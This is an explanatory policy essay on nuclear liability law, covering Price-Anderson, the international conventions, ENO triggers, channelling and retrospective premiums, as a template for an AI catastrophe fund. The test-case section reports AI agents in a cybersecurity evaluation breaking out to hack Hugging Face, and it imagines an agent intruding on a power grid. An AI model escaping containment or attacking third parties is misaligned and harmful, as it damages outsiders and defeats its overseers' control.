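# Nuclear liability pools and conventions as models for an AI catastrophe fund

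## Why nuclear power has its own compensation system and why it is proposed for AI

A nuclear liability regime is special law that determines who compensates the public after an accident at a civil nuclear plant, how much they owe, and where the money comes from. The United States created the first one in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, and other countries followed, many of them through international conventions. These laws usually make the plant's operator liable without proof of fault, often limit that liability, and require the operator to carry insurance, with the rest of the industry or the state providing further money if the insurance runs out. Lawyers and policy researchers have proposed a similar fund for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether the arrangement would work for AI depends on what problem it solved for nuclear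 power, starting with the limits of ordinary liability and insurance.

### Where ordinary liability and insurance fail

After an ordinary accident, the victim sues for negligence. She must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that the failure caused her harm, and how much she lost. Under *strict liability*, she must prove only cause and loss, not fault. Both rules compensate the victim and give anyone who runs a dangerous activity a reason to be careful, because they must pay for harm to others.

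Most firms prefer to pay an insurer a fixed premium rather than risk a large claim. Suppose 10,000 firms each face an independent 1-in-100 chance per year of a $100,000 claim. The expected cost is $1,000 per firm. The insurer should see about 100 claims a year, and the actual number will nearly always fall between 70 and 130, so a premium of $1,300 per firm covers the claims even in a bad year. This works because of three conditions that a possible nuclear catastrophe does not meet: the losses are small relative to the insurer's capital, past claims show how often they happen, and they happen independently.

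The first reason is that an accident can cause more damage than the responsible firm can pay for. Suppose a firm has assets of $1 billion and its plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $1 million because they cannot lose more than the firm. A safety system that removed the danger for $5 million a year would be worthwhile for society, but the firm would lose money by buying it. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment-proof* because it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because it removes the need to prove fault but the firm still lacks the money to pay.

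Reactor insurance was also hard to price. Insurers in the 1950s had almost no accident records and had to rely on engineers' guesses, whereas motor insurers have data on millions of collisions. A serious reactor accident also causes many claims at once, which is called a *correlated loss*, and selling more policies to the plant's neighbours makes that loss larger. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report drafted for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists much the same obstacles for insurers: catastrophic potential, poor predictability, very few plants over which to spread the risk, and little premium income.

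Insurers and legislators have a few devices against these failures. In a *liability pool*, several insurers or firms jointly cover a loss too large for one to cover alone. A *liability cap* is the legal maximum that the liable party or industry must pay for one event, and it gives the insurer a worst case to plan for. *Pre-funding* means securing money for victims before an accident, through cash, insurance or a binding promise to pay. A promise costs the least to make but is the easiest to break. A *government backstop* is public money committed in advance to pay losses above what private parties cover. These devices change who bears the loss from an accident but do not make the accident smaller.

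### The bargain of 1957

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned every reactor and bore the risk. A new act in 1954 let private companies own reactors. It also required companies that leased nuclear material from the government to hold the government harmless for any damage, which left the companies with the whole liability. At the 1954 hearings, before the act passed, Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that a major accident could cost more than the entire assets of any contractor or insurance company. He asked for government cover above whatever private insurers could sell (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984).

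The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, opened its records to a group of insurance executives. They reported in June 1955 that the potential for catastrophe, though remote, was more serious than anything then known in industry. No existing policy came close to covering such a loss. The most cover that any American industry had obtained was $15 million, according to Mazuzan and Walker. Butler, an insurer writing in the pools' first years, guesses in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* that American and foreign insurers together could previously cover $20 million or less for any one liability risk.

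The insurers therefore formed pools. In the spring of 1956 the organisers of the larger pool wrote to every listed stock company that sold general liability cover and asked each to commit at least $25,000 per plant. By Butler's count, 141 stock companies eventually committed $46.5 million per plant and 105 mutual companies (insurers owned by their policyholders) committed another $13.5 million, for a deliberately round total of $60 million. The members agreed to insure reactors only through the pools. Earlier pools had lost money, and their members had been free to hand over only the risks they disliked.

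They also excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary liability policies. Otherwise reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, would have paid for the same accident twice, and the pools needed them for roughly 30 percent of the capacity. Every property and liability policy in the United States still excludes nuclear accidents, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Even with these precautions, the pools' premiums were small compared with the losses they might have to cover. The stock companies' pool expected less than $1 million in premiums for 1959, and at that rate one full loss would have used up more than 46 years of income.

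The utilities said $60 million was not enough. Hudson Searing, president of Consolidated Edison, had testified in 1955 that a lack of insurance would not delay his company's reactor. In March 1956, however, he told a closed seminar with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the company would build the plant but would not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction.

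It is hard to tell how much of this was refusal and how much was bargaining. Searing hardened his position just after two congressmen had introduced bills to protect the industry. In January 1956, a panel advising the Joint Committee had concluded that the lack of insurance could not delay anything substantial for another two or three years, and it wanted federal insurance only as a last resort. Representative Chet Holifield had already complained that companies which had campaigned for private nuclear power were "suddenly becoming a little coy". Still, the gap in coverage was real. The insurers said they could not carry the full risk, and Butler notes that they never opposed government indemnity for losses above the amount they covered.

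The size of the government's share was still undecided. The AEC's staff wanted an unlimited indemnity, arguing that any ceiling would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation. The Bureau of the Budget objected that a free indemnity would be a subsidy, and the AEC reluctantly added an annual charge. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance man who chaired the Joint Committee, thought Congress would never approve an unlimited commitment. His staff director, James Ramey, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Mazuzan and Walker found no hard evidence behind the figure.

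### What an accident might cost

A damage estimate arrived only in March 1957, some ten months after Anderson had put the $500 million into a bill. The Joint Committee had requested it for its work on the indemnity law, and Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote most of it. The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740) estimated the effects of the worst possible accidents at a typical reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. According to Butler, the estimates ranged from no casualties to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, and from $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, confirms the top figures for deaths and damage and explains that they assumed a sudden loss of coolant and the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment building.

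The study's estimate of the probability of such an accident was weaker than its estimate of the damage. In his covering letter, the AEC's acting chairman reported that some experts refused to give a number, while others put the odds between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. For a $7 billion accident, those odds imply an expected annual loss of between $7 and $70,000 per reactor, and an insurer could have defended either figure as the basis for a premium. Wellock writes that the AEC itself held to odds of about one in a million while conceding that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact value.

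An update in the mid-1960s did not narrow the range of estimates. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new worst case as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of property damage, higher because reactors had grown. One contractor, using very limited operating data, estimated that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. Another method gave much lower frequencies. Even its most pessimistic estimate implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the estimates were useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

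President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on 2 September 1957 with Anderson's figure unchanged. Owners of large power reactors had to buy all the liability insurance the market offered, which was then $60 million. The government would indemnify them, and anyone else who might be liable, for up to $500 million more. The act capped liability at $560 million, and a court would divide the money if claims exceeded that. The cap was 8 percent of the worst property damage estimated in WASH-740. Given the chronology, it most likely reflected a judgement about what Congress would pass.

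### Two aims that can conflict

According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the Price-Anderson Act was meant to ensure that adequate funds would be available to the public after a catastrophic accident, and to keep the threat of enormous claims from deterring private investment. Accounts differ on which objective they put first. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) opens with the assertion, widespread early on, that commercial nuclear power would require liability limits for utilities and reactor suppliers. Mazuzan and Walker credit a Columbia University study of March 1956, commissioned by the nuclear industry's association, with helping to give protection of the public equal weight.

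The aims of compensating victims and reassuring investors are partly compatible. A large insured fund gives victims a payer that will not go bankrupt and limits investors' liability to a known amount. The aims conflict over where to set the cap. If the state adds nothing, a lower cap reassures investors but leaves less money for victims of the largest accidents. The 1957 Act eased this conflict by having taxpayers cover damages between $60 million and $560 million. Above $560 million, victims could only hope that Congress would pass another act to help them.

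GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later supported keeping the Act's indemnities, which were designed to get a young industry started but became permanent. It argued that many of the original premises still held: a serious accident remained possible, private insurance could not fully cover one, and industry would not take the risk without protection.

### Three systems

The **Price-Anderson Act** now runs to the end of 2065. For large reactors, Congress has replaced the federal indemnity with two layers of industry money. Before any accident, the operator buys the *primary layer*, the insurance that pays first. The second layer is the *retrospective premium*, which every member of the industry owes only after an accident has exceeded the primary layer. The two layers total more than $16 billion, according to the NRC. The only major accident to draw on the system was Three Mile Island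 in 1979, which cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the primary layer. This record is good evidence of how the system handles a modest loss, but very little evidence of how it would handle a catastrophic one.

Other countries adopted treaties, because fallout crosses borders and a victim in one country may have to claim against an operator in another. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 each have later protocols and supplements. Arceneaux and colleagues trace both conventions back to Price-Anderson. A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, dates from 1997 and came into force in 2015. It draws heavily on the other two and adds a layer of international funding.

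**Japan's** 1961 compensation law makes operators strictly liable without limit, but requires them to hold financial security for only part of what they might owe. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant and caused damage that Arceneaux and colleagues put above $200 billion. The operator did not have enough money to meet its liability, so the state set up a public body to help it pay claims.

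### Why the model is proposed for AI

Advocates see the same failures in frontier AI. A developer could cause more harm than it could pay for, insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set premiums, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims everywhere at once. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed strict, exclusive and capped liability for developers, with compulsory insurance, and added that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger, so a premium charged now would correct them sooner than a later lawsuit. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, but grants that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes nuclear insurance as a long-running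 success at pricing a rare and severe risk, but notes that policy limits spare insurers any truly catastrophic loss. The success is therefore limited to the insured layer. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also doubts the public layer, and asks what would justify spending public money to underwrite private technological risk when the public good is less plain than it is with vaccines or energy.

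Anyone who wanted to build such a fund would have to decide, roughly in this order:

- which events bring the special rules into play (the *trigger*), who must pay for them, and whether to direct all claims, or their cost, to one party (*channelling*);
- how much money to secure before an accident, and in what form;
- where liability stops;
- what the public carries above that point, and how large an *implicit subsidy* this is, meaning the value to the industry of accident costs that it does not have to insure or pay;
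- how to cover victims in other countries;
- how to receive, value and pay claims;
- how to make the fund reduce the chance of an accident as well as pay for one;
- whether the result is fair to the people who live with the risk.

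## Deciding which events count and who must pay

A compensation fund needs rules for when it pays and whom it charges. Under American nuclear law, an event that meets a broad definition makes the fund available, and if it also meets a much narrower definition, defendants lose most of their defences. The accident at Three Mile Island met only the broad definition.

### The American triggers

Congress defined a *nuclear incident* as any occurrence in the United States that causes injury, sickness, death, property damage or loss of the use of property through the "radioactive, toxic, explosive, or other hazardous properties" of nuclear material. The definition includes harm to victims who live abroad and sets no minimum size, so a leak that hurts one neighbour qualifies. The insurance and the liability cap then apply, and the defendant can move the case to a federal court. The scheme does not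 cover workers' compensation claims, losses from acts of war, or damage to the plant's own site.

Even this broad definition left room for argument. The courts have split over it, according to the draft report by Arceneaux and colleagues that NRC chairman Hanson approved in *Response Sheet* (2021). Some judges have required the occurrence to take place at a site the NRC licenses, while others have accepted any event that does harm through nuclear material. In 1981 GAO examined whether the Act also covered people who fled a release that seemed imminent but never came. Congress did not settle the question until 1988, when it added "precautionary evacuation" to the liabilities the system covers. An AI statute would face the same question if, say, hospitals shut down their networks to escape an attack that never reached them.

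The narrower trigger is the *extraordinary nuclear occurrence* (ENO), which Congress added in 1966. A victim of an ordinary nuclear incident might have to prove negligence, but after an ENO, defendants waive that issue. OpenJurist's copy of the statute, *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, lists the waivers. Defendants may not argue that they took care, that the victim was careless, or that charities and governments are immune from suit. They also may not argue that the claim came too late if the victim sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause. They may still argue that the victim failed to limit the loss or caused the accident on purpose. The victim must still prove that the accident caused an injury and what the injury cost.

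The NRC decides whether an event is an ENO. It applies two tests, and an event must pass both:

- **Release.** Under NRC's *§ 140.84 Criterion I*, the agency can look for people offsite who "were, could have been, or might be exposed" to radiation above set doses. The threshold for the whole body is 20 rem, a unit of radiation dose. Heavy contamination of land or property also counts.
- **Damage.** Under NRC's *§ 140.85 Criterion II*, it is enough that the event kills or puts in hospital five people offsite within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury, or that one person suffers $2.5 million of damage. Total offsite damage of $5 million also suffices.

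The Three Mile Island accident did not meet the release test. NRC (1980) estimated that the largest dose anyone received was about 75 millirem, less than half a percent of the whole-body threshold. NRC staff also calculated doses for a hypothetical person who kept moving into the area of highest radiation throughout the accident, and these were still below the threshold. Lawyers for the residents argued that a child who stayed downwind at the site boundary for the roughly 40 days of iodine releases would have received a thyroid dose that met the threshold. The commissioners refused to base a decision on a scenario so far from anything that could have happened.

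They made no finding on damage, because both tests had to be met and one had already failed. It is fairly clear that the accident would have met the dollar test. The insurers' eventual bill was about fourteen times the $5 million threshold, and most of it was for evacuation, according to *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, an NRC staff paper (Travers, 2000). Congress had in mind a sudden, large release of radiation, but in this accident people lost money because they fled.

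After the decision, the residents had to rely on ordinary state and federal law. Almost every state has since adopted some form of strict liability, and the draft Hanson approved concludes that the ENO matters less as a result. But it also reports that when the NRC has not declared an ENO, most federal courts still ask whether the defendant exposed the plaintiff to more radiation than federal limits allow. A victim who cannot show this may lose, so a declaration would still help.

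In 1985 the NRC tried to fix the tests by proposing three alternatives. Two lowered the whole-body threshold to 5 rem and replaced estimates of property damage with facts that officials can count quickly, such as the number of people evacuated or out of work. The third dropped the separate damage test and relied on radiation or contamination alone. The agency withdrew all three in 2000. Travers argued that 5 rem was close to the dose that regulations allowed nuclear workers to receive, and that Congress wanted both tests and meant the waivers for exceptional events. Public Citizen complained in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) that it had waited 21 years for this answer to its petition.

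### Directing the bill to one party

A reactor accident may involve the utility, the designer, the maker of a faulty valve and the firm that serviced it. Nuclear law makes the operator pay, in one of two ways. Under *legal channelling*, the rule in the Paris and Vienna conventions, victims can sue only the operator. Under *economic channelling*, the American rule, victims can sue anyone whom state law makes liable, but the operator's cover pays. After Three Mile Island, that cover protected the plant's owners and the companies that had designed, equipped or maintained it, so residents could claim without first working out which of them was to blame.

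The main reason for channelling is insurance. If the operator and four suppliers had each needed a separate policy in 1957, the American pools would have had to split their $60 million into five policies of $12 million, because one accident could produce a full claim on every policy. Channelling lets insurers use the whole $60 million to cover the operator. It also reduces legal costs, since the defendants have little reason to spend years blaming each other. Economic channelling saves less on legal costs because suppliers remain defendants, but this also means their designs and maintenance records can come out in evidence.

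Channelling gives a valve maker less reason to make good valves, as critics object, because it will never have to pay for harm to the public. But a defective part can also destroy the reactor, and the owner may recover that loss from the supplier if their contract allows it. At Three Mile Island, the worst physical damage was to the plant itself. Operators can also inspect what they buy and stop buying from a careless firm, though how well this works depends on whether they have the expertise to detect a bad part and another supplier to turn to.

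India tried to keep suppliers exposed to liability. Its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 made the operator pay victims first, but let it recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard services had caused the accident. The international conventions allow such *recourse* only where a written contract provides for it or where someone caused the damage deliberately. Indian legislators had in mind the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak at an American-controlled pesticide plant killed thousands. Many Indians felt that the plant's foreign parent company had paid too little.

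Foreign vendors and Indian component makers disliked the clause because their potential liability no longer depended on the price of the part they sold. India created an insurance pool in 2015 that could cover suppliers as well as operators, but American and French companies still built no reactors there. Russia continued to build under an arrangement that predated the Act. Price disputes and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the American reactor builder, also held projects back, so liability explains only part of the delay.

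The SHANTI Act of 2025 repealed the 2010 Act and dropped its special recourse for defective equipment, but kept recourse under a written contract or for deliberate harm. The government wanted private and foreign money for a large expansion of nuclear power, and wanted Indian law to match the rules vendors met elsewhere. An operator with enough bargaining power can still write supplier liability into a contract. Nobody knows whether the 2010 clause made equipment safer, because no Indian accident ever tested it. But the clause did show that suppliers who can sell elsewhere may stay away rather than accept an open-ended risk.

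### The "Critical AI Occurrence"

Trout proposes a special trigger for AI, the *Critical AI Occurrence*, an event that causes catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them. He leaves the exact criteria to legislators but suggests they could include a monetary threshold, certain technical failures, certain kinds of threat such as biological or nuclear weapons, and harm to certain targets such as critical infrastructure. After such an event, the developer would be strictly liable on nearly the same terms that American nuclear operators accept after an ENO.

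The words "easily could have" considerably change how the scheme treats events that do modest damage but could have done far more. A near miss that harms nobody still produces no claims. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a power company's control system, corrupts some files and leaves without cutting off the electricity. Under an ordinary dollar threshold, the company would have to sue for negligence, but under Trout's definition it could recover its repair costs without proving fault. Developers would start paying and insurers would start seeing claims before the first catastrophe, and that early information is probably too valuable to give up.

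The word "easily" would be hard to apply, because lawyers could argue for years about how close a blackout came to becoming a catastrophe. The NRC faced a similar problem when it had to decide which hypothetical victims to count at Three Mile Island. It accepted reasonable scenarios and rejected one in which a child was held downwind. An AI statute could take a similar approach and base the test on how many working safeguards remained between the event and a catastrophe. The event would qualify if at most one remained.

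Trout also wants the developer's liability to be exclusive, so that victims could not collect from the businesses that use the model. He cites research that finds developers are usually the party able to prevent harm at the lowest cost. Users become less able to prevent harm as models act more on their own and as developers come to know more than users about how the models behave. The insurance argument also applies, because having one liable party means fewer lawsuits and more cover from the same insurers.

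Nuclear law is an imperfect precedent for making AI developers exclusively liable, because it holds the company that runs the reactor liable and protects the company that designed it. A developer that sells a model to a hospital resembles the reactor's designer. If the developer instead runs the model on its own computers and the hospital uses it over the internet, the developer is both designer and operator, and the precedent fits much better. Exclusive liability would also protect a hospital that gave an AI agent far more access to its network than the job required. Developers could address this in their contracts by limiting what customers may connect the model to and recovering part of the loss from those who ignore the limits.

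### Three test cases

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Exclusive developer liability handles this case well because OpenAI had built and was running the agents, and Hugging Face was an outsider. In an ordinary lawsuit, Hugging Face might have to prove that OpenAI had been careless in containing the agents, and OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face's security was weak. Strict liability with the ENO waivers would remove both arguments.

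Whether the breach would count as a Critical AI Occurrence depends on which of Trout's criteria the legislature adopted. A threshold of, for example, $1 billion in actual losses would probably exclude it. A criterion based on technical failure, such as agents leaving a test environment and attacking a third party, would include it. A statute that covered only models on sale to the public could exclude it, because the agents were in a test. American courts have already faced a similar dispute over whether a nuclear incident must happen at a licensed site.

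Suppose a criminal uses a commercial model to plan an attack on a water system. In ordinary tort law, the developer could argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation, and the victims would have to show that such misuse was foreseeable. Exclusive liability would make the developer pay anyway, giving victims a solvent defendant and the developer a reason to detect misuse.

A carelessly drafted AI statute would also protect criminals who use AI to cause harm. American nuclear cover extends to anyone who may be legally liable, and a rule that only the developer can be sued would protect criminals even more. The statute should let the developer or the fund recover what it can from anyone who caused the harm deliberately, as the nuclear conventions do. Legislators would have to treat attacks by foreign states separately, since Price-Anderson excludes acts of war and an AI-assisted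 attack may be hard to classify.

**A modified open-weight model.** Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download the model, train it further to remove its safeguards, and run it privately. Suppose one person does this and another uses the modified model to cause a catastrophe. The original developer cannot monitor, correct or withdraw that model, so its last chance to prevent the harm was when it decided whether to publish the weights.

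Exclusive liability fits downloadable models worst. If the original developer always pays, it has good reason to be careful about publishing, but it must insure against every later modification for as long as copies exist. If liability passes to whoever modified the model, the developer can escape it by letting someone else remove the safeguards, and that person may have no money. Nuclear law can transfer liability along with nuclear material because the recipient is normally another operator with its own insurance, but someone who downloads a model need not have any.

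A compromise would keep the original developer liable for dangerous abilities the model had when published, including those that a cheap and predictable modification would expose. A company that added a major new ability through its own large training run would become liable for that ability and have to carry insurance. There would still be hard cases in between, but liability would at least depend on a decision that somebody could have made differently.

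### Proving that the model caused the harm

Radiation cases show how hard it can be to prove what caused an illness. Cancer may appear decades after an exposure, and a tumour caused by radiation usually looks like any other. Most states require a plaintiff to prove that the accident more likely than not caused the illness. In *Cotroneo v. Shaw Environment & Infrastructure* (2011), the plaintiffs showed that radiation had reached them but could not rule out other plausible causes, and the court dismissed their case.

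A made-up town shows how harsh this rule can be. Suppose a release reaches 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 would have developed cancer anyway, and causes 100 more cases. The chance that the accident caused any one patient's cancer is the extra risk divided by the total risk:

(21% − 20%) ÷ 21% ≈ 4.8%

The accident certainly caused 100 cancers, but no patient can show that it was the more likely cause of their own. A plaintiff who relied on statistics alone would win only if the exposure had more than doubled the risk.

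A presidential commission studied the problem in 1990, as the draft Hanson approved recounts, and compared four rules. If each cancer costs $500,000, the true harm in the town is $50 million, and the rules would pay as follows:

| Rule | Who collects | Each receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone exposed for the added risk | 10,000 people | $5,000 | $50 million |
| Relax proof and pay every cancer patient | 2,100 patients | $500,000 | $1.05 billion |
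| Require proof that the accident was the likelier cause | nobody | nothing | nothing |
| Pay each patient according to probability | 2,100 patients | about $23,800 | $50 million |

The commission preferred to pay each patient according to the probability that the accident caused the illness, with nothing for patients below a minimum probability. A minimum of 5 percent would exclude everyone in this town. The commission objected that paying for added risk would give money to people who never fell ill and too little to those who did, and that relaxing the standard of proof would make the industry pay for cancers it had not caused. Congress held hearings on the report but did nothing further, so state law still governs.

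Proof should be easier for many AI accidents than for radiation-related cancers. A developer that hosts its own model can keep a record of what users asked, what the model produced and when, while cancer investigators have nothing comparable. Harm from a cyberattack also often appears within days. After the Hugging Face breach, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

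But the developer holds these records, and it is also the defendant. A statute should require developers to preserve them and, if the records go missing, should let a court presume that the model caused the harm. For an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no records at all. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, instruments outside the plant measured the radiation.

Misuse raises a harder problem, because records can show that a criminal used the model without showing that its help mattered. He might have found the same instructions in a textbook. Suppose experts estimate that the model raised his chance of success from 2 percent to 3 percent. By the same calculation as for the cancers, the model accounts for one third of the probability, and victims who had to prove that it was more likely than not the cause would recover nothing. If it raised his chance from 2 percent to 5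 percent, its share would be 60 percent and they would recover in full. No court could measure these numbers precisely, and each side would hire experts to defend its own estimates. For catastrophic misuse, a statute could instead make the developer liable if the model gave substantial help with a step that the developer's safeguards were meant to block. Courts could apply that test, although it would sometimes make a developer liable for harm that would have happened anyway.

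### Choices for the statute

The dollar threshold is easy to write into a statute but slow to apply. Three Mile Island's costs emerged over years, and much of the argument concerned property values and lost business. The NRC's abandoned 1985 proposals included the good idea of counting facts that officials can establish within weeks. For AI, these might include how many people lost power or medical care and how many organisations had to shut down their systems. A statute could accept either such a count or a dollar estimate, and adjust the dollar figure for inflation. Trout's near misses would need a separate criterion because their losses are low by definition.

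An AI catastrophe fund needs to define the **type of harm** it covers more tightly than nuclear law does. Nuclear law is limited to harm caused by the hazardous properties of nuclear material, but AI has no similar physical limit. A definition that covered any harm from an AI model's output would include libel, bad investment advice and faulty translations. The fund could cover deaths, injuries, physical damage and the interruption of essential services, and leave the rest to ordinary law. It should also explicitly cover the costs of reasonable precautions from the start, since Congress took until 1988 to do that for nuclear evacuations. It is harder to decide whether to cover lost data and lost income. Excluding them would leave out most of the damage from a large cyberattack, but including every indirect business loss could exhaust the fund before injured people received anything.

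Someone must also certify the event. The NRC had technical staff and written criteria, and Congress barred courts from reviewing its decision so that victims could recover quickly. It still took more than a year to decide that Three Mile Island did not qualify. A regulator may also hesitate to declare a catastrophe in an industry it supervises. An independent panel with access to the developer's records and a deadline of perhaps 90 days would reduce both problems. If the panel missed the deadline, victims could ask a court to decide. A refusal to certify should leave victims' ordinary claims intact, as the NRC's refusal did.

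Victims and insurers have opposing interests in the **time limit** for claims, because insurers want to know when a policy can no longer produce them. After an ENO, American victims have three years from the day they learn, or reasonably could have learned, of the injury and its cause. Until 1988, they also had to claim within a fixed period after the accident, at first 10 years and later 20. Congress abolished that limit because radiation injuries can take so long to appear. Most AI harm will probably surface sooner, but malicious code can sit unnoticed in a system, and a victim may learn of the damage long before learning that a model contributed to it. The three-year rule suits such cases because the period starts only when the victim could have known the cause. For open-weight models, legislators would also have to decide whether the period for claims ever ends, because copies remain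 in circulation.

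## Assembling the money under the Price-Anderson Act

Suppose an accident at an American nuclear plant causes $10 billion of damage to people and property outside the site. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of all the country's large reactors, including the one that failed, then owe the remaining $9.5 billion, divided equally among the reactors. With 95 reactors in the scheme, each share is $100 million, which the law lets owners pay over slightly more than four years. No accident has yet required owners to make these shared payments.

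### The insurance that pays first

Operators of large reactors buy the primary layer from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the only pool that sells nuclear liability insurance in the United States. ANI descends from the stock companies' pool of 1956. It issues policies, collects premiums and handles claims, but its members, which numbered 23 in 2019, provide the money behind the policies. Each member promises to pay a fixed share of any loss and does not have to cover for another member that fails to pay.

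The draft report that Hanson approved breaks down this capacity for 2019, when the limit was $450 million per site. ANI's members kept 66 percent of the risk, or about $297 million. They passed 27.1 percent, about $122 million, to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the rest to reinsurers around the world. Nuclear Electric is the nuclear industry's own mutual insurer, so utilities were in effect insuring each other for more than a quarter of the nominally private insurance. ANI's members have become more willing to hold the risk themselves since 1998, when they kept only 31.1 percent.

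The size of the primary layer depends on what insurers will sell, not on how much damage an accident could do. OpenJurist's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, a copy of the governing statute, requires large reactors to carry the most private cover available "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms". That amount has risen in twelve steps, from $60 million in 1957 to $500 million today. The NRC announced the latest increase in October 2023, according to the American Nuclear Society. After inflation, however, insurers offered less per site in 2019 than in 1957, despite only one major accident in those six decades. The original $60 million was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars, while ANI was selling $450 million of cover that year.

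ANI has never lowered its limit, although several members left the pool because they feared terrorism at nuclear plants and another left after Fukushima. It raised the limit soon after Three Mile Island, and raised it by half in 2003, after the attacks of September 2001 had unsettled much of the insurance market. ANI can cover terrorism because the federal government reinsures that risk. If the government stopped, ANI would probably replace the separate limits for each site with one limit for the whole industry.

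By the NRC's figures, an operator with a single reactor paid ANI about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22 percent of the limit. ANI's underwriters still set premiums largely by judgement, considering the reactor's type, size and containment, the people and property nearby, and its operating record. The average site paid about $1.5 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 54 sites, which implies roughly $81 million a year. One full loss would therefore use up about six years of the industry's premiums, compared with 46 years for the stock companies' pool in 1959. Recovering the loss would take longer than six years, because ANI refunds part of the premiums when claims are low.

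The $500 million has to last for the whole life of the site. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* calls it a "single lifetime aggregate limit", and both claims and legal costs reduce it. ANI does not have to restore the limit after a loss, but it generally has.

### Why ordinary policies exclude nuclear damage

The nuclear exclusion in ordinary policies protects the pool's members as well as their reinsurers. Suppose an insurer has promised the pool $20 million. It also insures 5,000 homes near the plant for $300,000 each, and it has sold a $50 million liability policy to the company that made the reactor's valves. Without exclusions, one accident could cost it:

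$20 million + $1,500 million + $50 million = $1.57 billion

An insurer that pledges $20 million to the pool and excludes nuclear damage from its other policies can lose only that $20 million in a nuclear accident. This limit lets it pledge more to the pool. The standard clause is the *Broad Form Nuclear Exclusion*, and ANI's policy for operators fits closely with it.

The NRC's simpler reason for the exclusion is that Price-Anderson already covers these claims. This works well for the valve maker, since the operator's policy protects suppliers too. The homeowner is worse off, because without the exclusion her ordinary policy would have paid for her house regardless of who caused the damage. Instead, she must claim against the operator, show that the accident caused her loss, and wait for the money to come in. If the money runs out, she has no insurance of her own to cover the loss.

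A pool for AI would need an exclusion for the same reason. Cyber, property and professional policies could all end up paying for one AI-caused blackout. The exclusion would be harder to word, because a clause that excluded every loss involving AI would leave a hospital uninsured when a transcription tool made a mistake, and no catastrophe fund would cover that either. Insurers could avoid this gap by excluding only events that an official panel had certified as catastrophes.

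### What the other reactors owe

The retrospective premium is at most $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, according to eCFR's *Title 10* (2026), the online text of the federal regulations. If claims and legal costs exceed both layers, the law adds a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which brings the maximum to about $165.9 million. For 95 reactors, the two layers come to:

- **without the surcharge:** 95 × $158.0 million + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion
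- **with the surcharge:** 95 × $165.9 million + $500 million ≈ $16.3 billion

The Congressional Research Service reached the same totals in February 2025, and the amounts in the regulations were unchanged in August 2026. The number of reactors is a little less certain. The NRC's July 2025 count of 95 consists of 94 operating reactors and San Onofre 1, a retired California reactor that still takes part. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service again counted 94 licensed reactors but gave no figure for the pool. Without San Onofre 1, the totals would be almost $0.2 billion lower. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors, which would add about half a billion dollars if all joined.

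None of this second-layer money exists yet. The NRC writes that the layer "contains about $15 billion", but it contains only promises. Even after a large accident, an owner pays no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so a full call would take more than six years:

$158.0 million ÷ $24.7 million a year ≈ 6.4 years

Together the 95 reactors would bring in at most $2.3 billion a year. After the $10 billion accident, victims could receive at most about $2.8 billion in the first year, including the primary insurance. The share of the maximum that can be collected each year has hardly changed since 1988, when Congress set a maximum of $63 million per reactor and a yearly limit of $10 million.

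Victims would not have to wait for the premiums if Congress approved a federal loan. When the yearly limit on premiums leaves too little to pay valid claims, the NRC must ask Congress for an advance, or borrow from the Treasury if Congress has approved that in an appropriation act. The premiums then repay the advance, and the interest appears to come out of the same capped premiums, which would leave less for victims. At 4 percent interest, and with the first payment due at once, the $15.0 billion of promised premiums would support an advance of about $13.5 billion.

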